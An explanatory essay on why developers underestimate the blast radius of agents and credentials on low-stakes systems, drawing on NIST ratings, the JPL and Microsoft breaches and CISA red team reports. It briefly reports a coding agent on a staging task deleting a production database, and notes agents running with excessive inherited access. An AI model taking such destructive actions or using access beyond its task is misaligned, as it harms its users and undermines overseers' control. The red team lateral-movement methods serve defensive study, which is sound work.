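# Why developers misjudge the blast radius of agents on supposedly low-stakes systems

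## What a blast radius is and how a claim of low stakes can be tested

The blast radius of a computer system is everything that someone could read, change, destroy or stop because that system went wrong. A credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) also has a blast radius. So does an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account with limited human direction. Organisations can't guard every system as closely as the most important one, so they rank their systems by importance, spend most of their effort on those at the top and treat the rest more loosely.

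Developers who give an agent wide permissions on an unimportant system assume that a fault or break-in there will stay on that system. The permissions carry little risk if this assumption is true, but if it is false, the system's importance is the wrong basis for setting them.

Software teams usually keep three environments: test, where they try software out; staging, where they rehearse a release; and production, where they run the version that real users and data depend on. Test and staging are the standard examples of low-stakes environments. But in April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent working on a staging task deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

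An agent that misunderstands its task can cross from one machine to another by accident, using whatever access it has or finds, where this once took a deliberate intruder. That access tends to be broad. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that users tend to grant too much access and grow tired of approval requests. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that agents inside companies usually run with the access of whoever created them. In an example from a healthcare governance specialist quoted there, an employee with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access, and the colleague can then get at the records through the agent.

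Checking permissions one at a time does not catch the danger that comes from combining them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may read from one place, write to another, start a workflow and approve someone else's access. Each of those permissions can look harmless on its own.

An agent's blast radius depends on the authority it really has. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) counts credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, delegated tokens and any other service that will act on the agent's behalf. A warning in the agent's instructions removes none of these. Jarmak says the blast radius ends where a new authorisation decision is required. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense, which includes all the damage that follows, but it gives a tester something definite to look for.

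### Rating by content and rating by reach

A criticality rating is the importance that an owner assigns to a system, such as low, medium or high. The most explicit public method for setting one comes from a 2008 guide for federal agencies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency first lists the types of information on a system. For each type, it judges how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they should not), integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get it when they need it). Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. The system's rating is the highest level assigned to any of its information types, which NIST calls the high water mark.

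This method rates a system by its content. The alternative is to rate it by its reach, meaning the other systems that someone could affect from it, directly or through several steps. The simplest way extends the high water mark by giving a system the highest content rating among itself and the systems in its reach.

A hypothetical company has a wiki server that holds office guides and meeting notes, and no secrets of its own. An engineer once saved a credential on it so that a page could display the status of the build server, which assembles and installs the company's software. The credential allows far more than reading the status. The build server installs updates on the payroll system and can change it.

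| System | What it holds | Rating by content | What someone could affect from it | Rating by reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki server | Office guides, meeting notes | Low | Build server, and through it payroll | High |
| Build server | Source code, release scripts | Moderate | Payroll | High |
| Payroll system | Salaries, bank details | High | Nothing further | High |

The wiki rates low by one method and high by the other, and both ratings are correct because the methods measure different things. The rating also depends on how far the assessor follows the wiki's connections. Someone who checks only direct links finds the build server, stops there, and rates the wiki moderate.

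The rating by reach is also far less stable. It rose when the engineer saved the credential, although the wiki's contents hardly changed and its owner may never have heard about it. It would drop back to low if somebody deleted the credential or replaced it with one that could only read the status page. On Jarmak's definition, payroll would lie outside the wiki's blast radius if a person had to approve every payroll change separately and really checked each one. Jarmak warns that reviewers who receive a stream of near-identical requests learn to approve them by reflex.

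NIST's 2008 guide covers almost exactly the wiki's situation. Where access to a low-impact system might give some form of access to others, the assessor must consider the sensitivity and criticality of all of them. But this instruction comes late, as an adjustment to a rating the assessor has already built from information types. An agency that does the main calculation and skims the adjustments will rate the wiki low. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early working draft of a revision, keeps the same order and again puts interconnected systems among the considerations at the end. The 2008 edition remains in circulation, and NIST announced that edition's appendices as a newly released dataset in slides from its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026).

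Doubts about the content method are nearly as old as the guide. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) argued that a low-impact system could become an attractive platform for attacking more important ones from inside. The article still supported matching protection to risk, but argued that it was getting harder to assign a meaningful level of risk to a single system.

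Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* argues that defenders keep inventories of machines, sorted by priority and business function, while an intruder sees which machine leads to which. In its example, hundreds of users log in to one shared server. Two of them administer workstations used by the administrators of a highly valued machine, so an intruder who controls the server can reach that machine in a few steps. Microsoft concludes that everything on such a path needs protection as thorough as the machine at the end of it. Research on agents also uses this approach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that define the scope of an action's impact as all the resources the actor can reach in a graph of permissions.

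Whether rating systems by reach would put every system on a connected network in the high category depends on the network. If it did, the ratings would be useless for making decisions. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, mapped which machines held administrator accounts that worked on which others in one real Windows network. After Powell merged near-duplicates, 3,389 systems remained. Of these, 889 had no such link to any other, and on average a system led to just under three others. Rating by reach would have left many low ratings on that network, at least as far as those accounts go. Powell cautions that the figures describe one network and should not be applied to others.

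### The routes by which harm travels

Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others through credentials, trust relations or network connections. Credentials feature in most accounts of it, and they are the route in the wiki example. Powell calls the usual pattern credential chaining, in which the credential on one machine opens a second, a credential there opens a third, and so on. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) limits lateral movement to hosts (single computers or virtual machines) on the same local network. The wider meaning is more useful for agents, since an agent can use a cloud token to go straight outside the local network.

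Shared services are easier to miss because people rarely think of them as a form of access. A software update server sends code to every machine that trusts it. Microsoft also lists print servers that distribute drivers and file servers that hold login scripts. Any of these servers may hold no confidential data.

An account can give indirect access to systems it has no rights on. If an administrator manages an important server from an ordinary workstation, anyone else with administrator rights on that workstation has a way to the server. A person may also use the same password on two networks that have no formal connection, which creates a link that no diagram shows. Segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, blocks many routes but does little about a password that works on both sides.

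Owners count on backups when everything else has failed. Jarmak treats a database and its backups as a single unit of failure whenever one credential can delete both, even if they look separate on the architecture diagram. An owner who rates a mistake as minor because "we can restore it" is assuming that no single credential can do this, often without having checked.

The last route needs no intrusion. NIST gives the example of weather information, which is not secret but is essential to air traffic control. If the system supplying it stops or sends wrong figures, the harm occurs in air traffic control, even though no one has gained unauthorised access. Neither segmentation nor a map of permissions helps here, because the two systems are connected by one organisation's need for the other's output. NIST allows an owner to raise a system's rating based on how many other systems rely on it.

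An owner can test a claim of low stakes on a single system by checking each of these routes in turn. For the routes that depend on permissions, Jarmak recommends tracing every credential source, network path and service that can act for the agent to the resources it reaches, then trying a forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity to see whether the system that should refuse it does. A list of the tools mentioned in the agent's instructions is not enough. The refusal holds only for the configuration tested, so the owner has to repeat the test when roles or tools change. To check business dependence, the owner needs to ask the people downstream what they would do if the system were gone tomorrow.

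### Four outcomes

To compare real incidents one needs a common way of saying how far each of them went. Four outcomes cover the ground, shown here with the wiki:

1. **The harm stayed on the first system.** An agent deletes wiki pages, and nothing else changes.
2. **It spread among equals.** The agent also wipes two other internal sites that the company rates low.
3. **It reached something rated higher.** Somebody changes the payroll system by way of the build server.
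4. **It reached another organisation.** The altered payroll system sends false instructions to the company's bank.

An incident that fits several of these descriptions belongs under the last one that applies. A compromise counts as contained if it stayed on the first system or spread only to systems that the owner rates as no more important. Compromises that reached another organisation's systems form a separate category, even when the damage was slight, because the first owner's ratings don't cover those systems.

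The sorting tests the specific belief that harm does not spread from unimportant systems to important ones. A contained compromise can still be serious, because a company could lose all of its low-rated systems in a day without the harm reaching an important one.

The test also depends on the rating the owner gave before anything happened. An owner who has just seen payroll change through the wiki is unlikely to keep calling the wiki minor, and an account written afterwards may not record the earlier view. The next best evidence is whether anyone monitored the system, whether it was exempt from the usual rules, and whether anyone remembered it existed. This is weaker evidence than a written rating, because a shortage of staff can cause neglect as easily as a judgement that the system did not matter.

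### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

Much of the public evidence consists of postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident's causes and effects, usually by the organisation affected. They are good evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. Jarmak draws the same distinction for self-reported agent incidents. One well-documented case is still enough to refute the claim that nothing on a test machine could ever affect production.

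Published accounts of incidents overrepresent those that harmed customers. A company has strong reasons to explain itself when customers have lost data or service, but almost none to report that an agent broke a test server and someone rebuilt it that afternoon.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 low-rated systems are compromised in a year, and that 50 of these compromises spread to something rated higher. If owners publish accounts of 40% of those 50 but only 2% of the 950 that were contained, readers will find 20 accounts of spread and 19 of containment. They might well conclude that about half of all such compromises spread, when the true figure is 5%. The true odds of spread are 1 to 19, but owners are 20 times as likely to publish an account when a compromise spreads, so the odds among published accounts are 20 to 19. Readers would need to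 know that factor of 20 to correct for the bias, and they can't learn it by reading more postmortems.

Owners can report only the spread they notice, which biases the public record toward understating it, though this bias is probably smaller than the one toward overstating it. Powell cites a 2017 study in which intruders stayed undetected for 191 days on average, so some compromises that look contained in the first week may not be.

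Better evidence has to come from a sample that wasn't selected by outcome. Powell's method is one way to get it, since it takes every machine on the network as a possible starting point, including those that lead nowhere. But it measures only what an intruder could reach. The model overstates the danger because it assumes that stealing a credential always works and that nobody notices. The count of just under three systems also omits the credentials that people leave on machines where they are logged in, which understates the danger.

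Recordings of whole networks come closer to real events. Larroche examines two public datasets that include red team activity, in which authorised specialists imitate attackers. Los Alamos National Laboratory released one in 2015. It covers about 16,000 hosts on a real network over 58 days and labels some of the red team's logins. DARPA, the US defence research agency, released the other in 2020. It comes from a simulated network of 1,000 workstations and includes system logs for only 500 of them. It does not label the red team's events, so researchers have had to identify them from a summary report and have arrived at different counts. Both datasets preserve the uneventful traffic that a postmortem would leave out, but they cannot show how often an ordinary fault spreads, because a red team spreads through a network deliberately.

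The most direct remedy would be for each organisation to keep a complete register. It would record its stakes ratings in advance, then log every compromise and agent error on systems rated low-stakes, along with the outcome, even when no harm followed. An outside body could draw a random sample from these registers without publishing anyone's name. Even a few hundred entries would give a better estimate of how often incidents spread than a much larger number of postmortems.

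## Two breaches that began on overlooked systems: NASA's laboratory and Microsoft's test account

NASA and Microsoft have each published a detailed account of a breach that began on a system outside their normal protections and reached systems they considered very important. Published incidents cannot show how often such breaches happen, but these two help explain how a competent organisation comes to overlook a system.

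### The Raspberry Pi at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, runs many of NASA's robotic space missions. The California Institute of Technology manages it under contract, but NASA remains responsible for the security of its data. In December 2018 the laboratory had 26,714 computer systems on three main networks: one for administration, one for missions, and one for the Deep Space Network, the giant antennas NASA uses to command interplanetary spacecraft and receive their data. These details and the account of the breach come from *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory*, a 2019 audit by NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

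The intruders got onto the network through a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that JPL's IT office had not authorised. The auditors do not identify who attached it or what it was for. Because the Pi was never registered, it also skipped the review in which JPL would have assessed its importance.

On paper, JPL required every device capable of joining its network to appear in a central database, and only registered and approved devices could connect. JPL also used the database to determine, among other things, which security plan covered a device. To add a device, an administrator had to request a tag number from a property representative, ask for the device to be entered in the database, and then link it to a security plan.

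To see how well this worked, the auditors chose 13 systems and spoke to the 11 administrators responsible for them. Four of the systems lacked a proper entry in the part of the database for applications reachable from outside. Eight of the 11 administrators kept their own spreadsheets and copied them into the database from time to time. One said he did not regularly enter new devices because the update function sometimes failed and he later forgot to enter them.

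None of these reasons involves a judgement about risk. The auditors do not report any administrator arguing that a device was too minor to register. Most administrators kept lists, but not the one the security staff used. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the audit includes only one person's explanation, so it can't establish why the Pi went unregistered. But it does make it plausible that somebody just put off registering it. Someone who does that hasn't underestimated the device's blast radius, because they haven't estimated it.

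The Pi was connected to important systems through a gateway that foreign space agencies, contractors and universities used to reach a shared environment for particular missions. JPL had not separated these partners from one another or limited each to the systems it was approved to use. The intruders moved between systems connected to the gateway, including several mission operations and the Deep Space Network. The NASA Office of Inspector General also says the intruders got in through an outside user's account, but it does not explain how that account was related to the Pi.

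JPL segmented its network after a theft of about 22 gigabytes in 2009, and segmented it further after another intrusion in 2014. In 2018, though, a small device could still lead an intruder far into the network through the gateway, where segmentation mattered most. Staff who remembered the earlier projects might have assumed this was no longer possible.

NASA also lacked a document that should have recorded the gateway's connections. Federal rules require written authorisation before an agency connects its systems to someone else's, usually in an interconnection security agreement, which sets out the security controls and includes a diagram of the connections. NASA had no such agreement with the outside user whose account the intruders used. JPL relied on a less detailed mission agreement with no diagram. The Johnson Space Center in Houston, which handles crewed programmes such as the International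 Space Station, discovered during the incident that it had no such agreement either. Its security officials told the auditors that an up-to-date agreement would have helped them decide what to do by identifying which systems and data the connection exposed, which they instead had to work out during the attack.

The intruders compromised four systems and got into two of the three main networks. They took 23 files, about 500 megabytes in all, from a major mission system. Two of the files contained information on the Mars Science Laboratory mission that falls under US arms export rules. The theft was small by volume compared with one in 2011, when intruders took 87 gigabytes from JPL.

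The amount of data stolen doesn't show how much the breach disrupted NASA. In May 2018 Johnson disconnected from the gateway because its officials feared that the intruders could cross into its mission systems and send malicious signals to crewed spacecraft. The auditors do not report that this happened. Johnson also stopped using data from the Deep Space Network in case somebody had corrupted it. It reconnected to the gateway in November 2018 and restored some spacecraft data in March 2019, but even then it did not trust all of the communications data. This part of the harm came from Johnson's dependence on the data, with no known intrusion at Johnson itself.

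JPL took about ten months to notice the intruders. The auditors found that staff were confused about who was supposed to watch for intrusions. Nine of the 11 administrators believed that they no longer had to review their system logs once a central tool collected them, and eight said they had no access to that tool. The central security staff regarded the administrators as the first line of defence. The auditors do not say that this confusion caused the ten-month delay, but it probably contributed. After JPL discovered the breach, four months passed before the Department of Homeland Security could scan the whole network and declare it clean, partly because JPL feared that the scan would disrupt its missions.

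A complete inventory would not have been enough to prevent the loss of the files. One of the four compromised systems was missing a patch for a known flaw, and the auditors trace the loss to that missing patch. The unregistered Pi, the open gateway and the missing patch all contributed, but the audit doesn't show how much each one mattered.

JPL responded by adding monitoring to its firewalls and reviewing its partners' access agreements. According to its officials, it also moved the gateway to a properly segmented part of the network. The NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that JPL require administrators to keep the database current, and that its security group check periodically whether they do. NASA accepted that recommendation and eight of the other nine, declining one that called for a formal process for searching for intruders already inside the network.

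The same audit found that JPL had also lost track of exemptions from its security rules. Administrators could apply for open-ended exemptions, and 153 were in force in October 2018, including 54 granted to people who had since left JPL. Nine of the 13 sampled systems had exemptions that were seven to 11 years old, and the representative for one system did not know it had any. JPL knew these systems existed, but after a manager approved a looser standard for each, perhaps for a good reason, nobody went back to check whether the reason still held.

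### Microsoft's test account

Microsoft's breach began on a system more like those exempted ones. In Microsoft's cloud, a tenant is an organisation's own separate area, with its own accounts, applications and settings. Microsoft's employees create tenants for testing as well as for real work. In late November 2023, intruders took over an account in what Microsoft describes as a legacy, non-production test tenant. The account did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Microsoft calls the intruders Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

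People tend to pay less attention to systems labelled "legacy", "non-production" or "test". Microsoft has not published any rating it gave the tenant, but one clue is that the tenant was evidently not held to rules that a new one would have had to follow. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would require multifactor authentication and other active protections.

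In its first public statement, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) promised to apply its current standards to its legacy systems at once, even where this would disrupt existing business processes. The promise suggests that Microsoft had left old systems alone partly to avoid disruption. The company does not say that this was the reason in this case, and neglect would explain the facts just as well.

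The tenant contained, or at least gave access to, an old test application. Applications in this system can hold their own permissions, separate from their users', and this one had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The intruders used it to get into corporate mailboxes. The application played the same role as the saved credential on the hypothetical wiki server.

The mailboxes belonged to what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its staff, including members of the senior leadership team and employees in cybersecurity and legal roles. The intruders took emails and attached documents. At first they seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after they got in. According to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing to the US financial regulator, it removed their access to the email accounts on about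 13 January.

In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the intruders had reached source code, production systems or customers' environments. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had since used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, though it still had no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the company was still trying to evict them.

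Although the January statement may have been accurate about the evidence at the time, anyone who relied on it to estimate the test account's blast radius would have underestimated it, because the stolen messages contained credentials. Some were secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. Rating the mailboxes by content alone would have left out whatever those credentials could give access to.

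The customers included the US government. In April 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of federal civilian networks, made public an emergency order, *ED 24-02* (2024). According to the order, the intruders had taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft, and for some agencies it contained passwords or other credentials. CISA called this a "grave and unacceptable risk". It ordered affected agencies to replace any credentials that might have leaked and to work out by 30 April what the stolen messages contained. CISA (2024) added in its public alert that organisations outside the federal government might also have been affected.

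The breach clearly spread beyond the test account to something more important. It is less certain that it also reached another organisation's systems. CISA wrote that the intruders were using the stolen details to gain, or attempt to gain, access to Microsoft's customers, but it did not name any agency system that they had entered. The agencies had to do a good deal of work whether or not the intruders got in.

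### Millions of unused tenants

Microsoft began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in early November 2023, some weeks before this breach began and two months before anyone noticed it. Bell (2024), in *Security above all else*, cited both this breach and an earlier one when Microsoft expanded the programme the following May. In another update that spring, Microsoft (2024) said it had moved thousands of engineers onto the work in response to Midnight Blizzard. The programme's clean-up figures therefore include both work prompted by the test account breach and work that would have happened anyway.

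Microsoft's reports give some idea of how many overlooked systems one company can accumulate. According to its *September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. Later figures come from *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report, and *Securing our future* (2026).

| Progress report | Unused applications removed | Unused tenants removed |
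|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 730,000 | 5.75 million |
| April 2025 | – | 6.3 million in total, 550,000 of them since September |
| November 2025 | A further 83,000 | A further 560,000 |
| July 2026 | 1.4 million | – |

If the November figure counts only removals since April, Microsoft removed nearly 6.9 million tenants in total. It gives no start date for the 1.4 million applications, so that figure may include the earlier removals. It also does not break the tenants down by creator or purpose. In the September 2024 report, Microsoft said it had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers. The first batch alone would come to up to 57 inactive tenants for each of them, too many to review by hand.

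Most of the 6.9 million unused tenants may have been empty and connected to nothing, so a developer who picked one at random and called it harmless might have been right nearly every time. Microsoft has not said how many had elevated access to anything else, which is the number needed to judge the risk.

But at this scale, being right about nearly every tenant is not enough. If only one tenant in 10,000 had access to something important, there would still have been about 690 of them, and the intruders needed only one. No one could have identified them from the label "inactive test tenant". Deleting unused systems in bulk made more sense than assessing them individually, probably because deletion doesn't require anyone to judge the stakes correctly.

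Deleting unused tenants does nothing about systems that people still use, and new test tenants keep appearing. Microsoft says in *Operationalizing security*, an article on the programme's lessons, that cleaning up unused tenants is difficult and that preventing the same risks from quietly returning is harder. The two later batches of more than half a million tenants each are consistent with this, although they could also be old tenants that the first sweep missed.

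Microsoft therefore changed how employees create test systems. It reported that by September 2024, employees who wanted a tenant for experiments had to use a new process that turns on secure settings from the start and limits the tenant's lifetime. A year later, Microsoft described a separate group of non-production tenants, under strict access controls, for testing, development and demonstrations. A time limit helps with the problem of the forgotten exemption, because a test system now expires unless somebody acts to keep it.

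Other measures deal with reach more directly. Microsoft tracks the share of its credentials that stay within the boundary they belong to, so that a secret found in one tenant does not open another. It reported a share of about 94% in April 2025, about 98% that November, and 98.7% in July 2026. The company has also been cutting back applications that hold more access than they need, and by November 2025 it had converted thousands of them. These applications are a different group from the unused ones, but there are so many that the old test application's elevated access is hard to treat as an isolated case.

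### An unlisted device and a misleading label

JPL's security staff had no record of the Pi. Microsoft's test tenant was accurately described as an old test system that real customers did not depend on, but that had no bearing on what someone could reach from it.

A complete inventory would have helped JPL more than Microsoft, although both failures are often blamed on poor inventory and both organisations drew that lesson. The NASA Office of Inspector General treats a complete list of devices as the basis for monitoring a network and responding to attacks, and Microsoft says that recent attacks had reinforced the importance of an up-to-date inventory. If JPL had enforced its own registration rule, somebody would have had to approve the Pi or take it off the network. At Microsoft, an entry reading "test application, legacy" would have satisfied an auditor checking that the list was complete,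 but it would have repeated the same misleading label. A useful entry would also have recorded what the application had permission to do and in which tenants.

Even a good entry goes out of date, as JPL's exemptions did. Microsoft now advises other companies to list and classify every tenant, and separately to examine how identities, code, configurations and networks combine into paths an attacker could follow. The second task is harder because the paths can change whenever anyone grants a permission.

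The two cases are limited evidence about AI agents because both involved skilled, patient intruders who were looking for a way into other systems. An agent that makes a mistake on a test system is usually not looking for one, and it might never have come across the old application's permissions. But an agent working with that application's own access would have started with elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment, without needing any skill to get them.

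Neither organisation has published an importance rating from before the breach or named the person or team that set up the system first breached. The auditors do not say how long the Pi had been on the network. Microsoft does not explain who gave a test application elevated access to the corporate environment, when they did so, or whether anyone still remembered the application by 2023. The published accounts therefore do not show whether the people responsible misjudged the consequences or never considered them.

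## What US government red teams reached from ordinary machines

The intruders at NASA and Microsoft left no account of what they were looking for or where they failed. A red team, by contrast, works towards known targets and records what happened, including what did not work. CISA carries out red team assessments for US government bodies and organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as water utilities. Four accounts it published between February 2023 and August 2026 cover five unnamed organisations.

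### How CISA tests a network

CISA usually runs these tests at the organisation's request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one that took about three months and had two phases. In the first, the team tried to get into the network, stay there unnoticed and reach what CISA calls sensitive business systems. In the second, it did things that should set off alarms. For example, it ran harmless mock ransomware on staff workstations, and two of the nine users reported it.

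A few insiders, known as trusted agents, know about the test and act as the team's contacts. Here they told the team which parts of the network contained sensitive systems and which systems to target. The organisation had identified these systems as important before the team broke into them, so hindsight could not have influenced the choice. The NASA and Microsoft reports contain no list of systems identified in advance. But CISA doesn't report how the organisations rated the machines where its teams started. These were mostly staff workstations and web servers, and one can only infer from this that the stakes seemed low.

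Failed attempts are also useful evidence. In the same test, the team sent tailored emails to 13 people, and one recipient ran the team's files. Security software that the team did not know about stopped the files and raised an alert, but nobody read it. The attempt would probably never have appeared in a report without the team's own notes.

### The same methods at two organisations

On 25 August 2026 CISA published "A Tale of Two SOCs", which describes two assessments it ran at the same time with similar methods. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of intrusion.

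Organisation A was a government body. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the team used deceptive emails to get onto four of its workstations. The team then took full control of the organisation's Windows domain, a group of computers and accounts managed by central servers. Anyone who controls those servers can log in to almost every machine in the domain. From there, the team reached three sensitive business systems and the organisation's cloud services. Nothing stopped the team, and it read the security staff's email to confirm that they had not noticed.

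Monitoring software had raised alerts, but Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that the software classed them as low or medium severity, and that analysts did not act on them because they were swamped with false alarms, some rated high. A severity label has the same weakness as a criticality rating based on content. It describes one event on one machine, and the early steps of an intrusion can each look minor on their own.

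Staff reviewed one genuine alert, from a server that manages other machines and was among the most consequential on the network. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the staff could not work out who owned the server or what it was for, and marked the alert as a false positive. CISA recommends protecting such servers as strictly as the ones that control the domain.

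At Organisation B, a water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and security staff isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). All three compromises had the mildest of the four outcomes used here to classify incidents, because the harm stayed on the first system.

CISA then restarted the exercise. The utility's trusted agents gave the team an ordinary, non-privileged host with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-ins. From that host, the team took control of the domain and reached sensitive business systems and the cloud. Some press reports describe Organisation B as having passed and others as fully compromised; both are accurate because they describe different parts of the test.

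The restart gives a rare comparison within a single network. The team got nowhere from the three workstations that staff quickly isolated, but it reached nearly everything when it could carry on from a similar machine. The machines probably had much the same reach, but fast isolation left the team no time to use it. Someone who knew only about the three isolated workstations might reasonably have concluded that a staff workstation at the utility had a small blast radius.

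Detection also helped protect the network that controls the utility's physical equipment. The team reached a guarded gateway machine at the edge of that network but could not operate from it because it could not connect out to the internet. The security staff then isolated the machine. The team never entered the control systems, although Paganini points out that the path to them was still there.

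Quick isolation did much less to protect the cloud. Staff blocked one compromised cloud account, but the red team got in through another that had too many permissions and no multifactor authentication. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the team reached every employee's email. The utility's monitoring detected unusual cloud activity only after the team had access.

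Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* adds that neither organisation had mature procedures for cancelling stolen access tokens, so cloud access could continue after other systems were cleaned up. Similarly, if an agent leaked a cloud token, isolating the machine it ran on would not cancel the token.

CISA attributes the difference between the two organisations to people and procedures. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, credits the utility's staff, who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act. It says the utility did not have a bigger budget. At Organisation A, analysts had no written procedure for escalating a problem, and those in different security centres could not see one another's alerts. These explanations are plausible, but the two organisations may also differ in other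 ways, and one pair of tests cannot show which difference mattered most.

Isolation limits the damage only when it happens faster than the damage spreads. Twenty minutes was fast enough against a human team trying to avoid attention, but an AI agent can issue many commands in that time, whether it is attacking or making a mistake. In December 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on new CISA guidance about this problem.

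SecurityBrief US reports that in a survey of 700 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 95% said they could detect unauthorised lateral movement, though 46% said they struggled to stop it. Illumio, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned the survey. Despite this confidence, nobody noticed CISA's team at Organisation A or in the first assessment that CISA published. The comparison is rough, because CISA's teams work hard to avoid detection.

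### What stood in the way in two earlier tests

That first assessment took place at a large critical infrastructure organisation with what CISA (2023) called a mature approach to security. The team moved between several geographically separate sites, and nobody detected it, even when it tried to provoke a response. It failed to get into two sensitive business systems it was targeting. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one, and it ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for the other.

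Only the multifactor authentication is evidence of a barrier in the network. CISA's deadline also limited the test, but a real intruder wouldn't have one, and those at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory went unnoticed for about ten months. The test was therefore not enough to show that both systems were safe.

CISA can also test federal agencies without asking or warning them, and it did so at a large one in 2023. The team first got onto a server through a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The server belonged to a separate group of machines running Oracle's Solaris operating system. CISA reports that the team took over the whole group, including systems that the agency classed as high-value, and found personal information there. The team could not move on to the agency's Windows network because it had no working credentials.

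The team got into the Windows network separately, by deceiving one employee with an email. From that employee's workstation, it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts, and nobody had changed them for more than eight years. The team then took control of the Windows domain and confirmed that it could get into some of the agency's most sensitive servers.

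An agent running on that workstation with the employee's ordinary access could probably have opened the same file without breaking into anything.

The team got Windows credentials after an employee elsewhere in the agency fell for a phishing email. It then showed that it could also have used them to move undetected from the Solaris machines into the Windows network. The agency had too little segmentation between the two, and the main obstacle had been the lack of a password. Anyone assessing the first server's reach early in the test, before the team had that password, would have counted only the Solaris machines.

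The team also reached another organisation. The agency's network trusted a partner's network, where the team obtained a credential but could not access any machines. That partner had a trust relationship with a third organisation, where the team accessed a machine. CISA says regular audits rarely identify or test paths like this, partly because the networks have different owners and legal agreements make this difficult.

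The agency had already identified some of its servers as especially valuable, but CISA's team noticed no extra protection on any of the ones it got into. Rating a system correctly does little good if nobody changes its permissions and controls to match.

After five months, CISA told the agency's security centre about the test because the centre did not appear to be investigating. System administrators had seen part of it and had spent weeks looking into the odd network activity without the centre's knowledge. The agency's forensics staff wrote a report on the original break-in, but it covered only the servers with the flaw and did not consider how far an intruder could spread from them. So the agency underestimated the blast radius even when it had evidence of a real break-in.

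### The risk that leaders accepted

The accounts of these tests contain little about what anyone expected beforehand, but *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, November 2024) records a decision that the tested organisation's leaders made before the test.

One of the organisation's public web servers ran outdated software with a known flaw. The security staff told management about the risk, and management chose to accept it rather than remove it. The security staff later set up a programme that invited outsiders to find and report flaws, and a participant got in through this one. The break-in helped the security staff win management's support for a fix.

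The fix did not work. The security staff put a traffic filter in front of the server but set it only to observe, not to block. They also did not know that someone, probably the same participant, had left a remote-control program on the server. CISA's team found the program and used it to get in.

Within a week the team had moved to several other servers and held keys that gave it full control of hundreds. After about two weeks it controlled the Windows domain. It also got into a management server and used a key there to get into six sensitive business systems. It then reached a dashboard that staff used to monitor physical equipment, perhaps the most important system it got into. Little time was left, so it did not try to do anything with the dashboard.

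The team found no way to compromise the equipment or reach the internal network it was on. But the team could alter data from the equipment, and the organisation used some of this data to make decisions about the equipment. The web server's blast radius therefore included those decisions.

The defenders slowed the team down. CISA considered the flaw serious enough to report immediately, and the organisation took the website off the public internet but left the server running. The organisation declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, its staff removed much of the team's access, leaving it on only four machines. Even so, the team got into some of the sensitive systems. The trusted agents and the team eventually agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the team and only watch, so the team might not have reached some of the systems it did after that if the defenders had kept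 blocking it.

To stop the team completely, the defenders would have had to shut down a critical server, which would have taken hundreds of systems down with it. A blast radius estimate that counts only what an intruder might damage leaves out the disruption caused by removing the intruder.

CISA concluded that the leaders "miscalculated the potential impact and likelihood" of someone using the flaw, but it does not publish their reasoning or any figures they used. A decision to accept a risk depends on both estimates, since a manager who expects a break-in to be disastrous may still accept the risk if it seems very unlikely. Readers cannot tell whether the leaders expected the damage to stop at the web server, thought the flaw too obscure for anyone to use, or never worked through the question.

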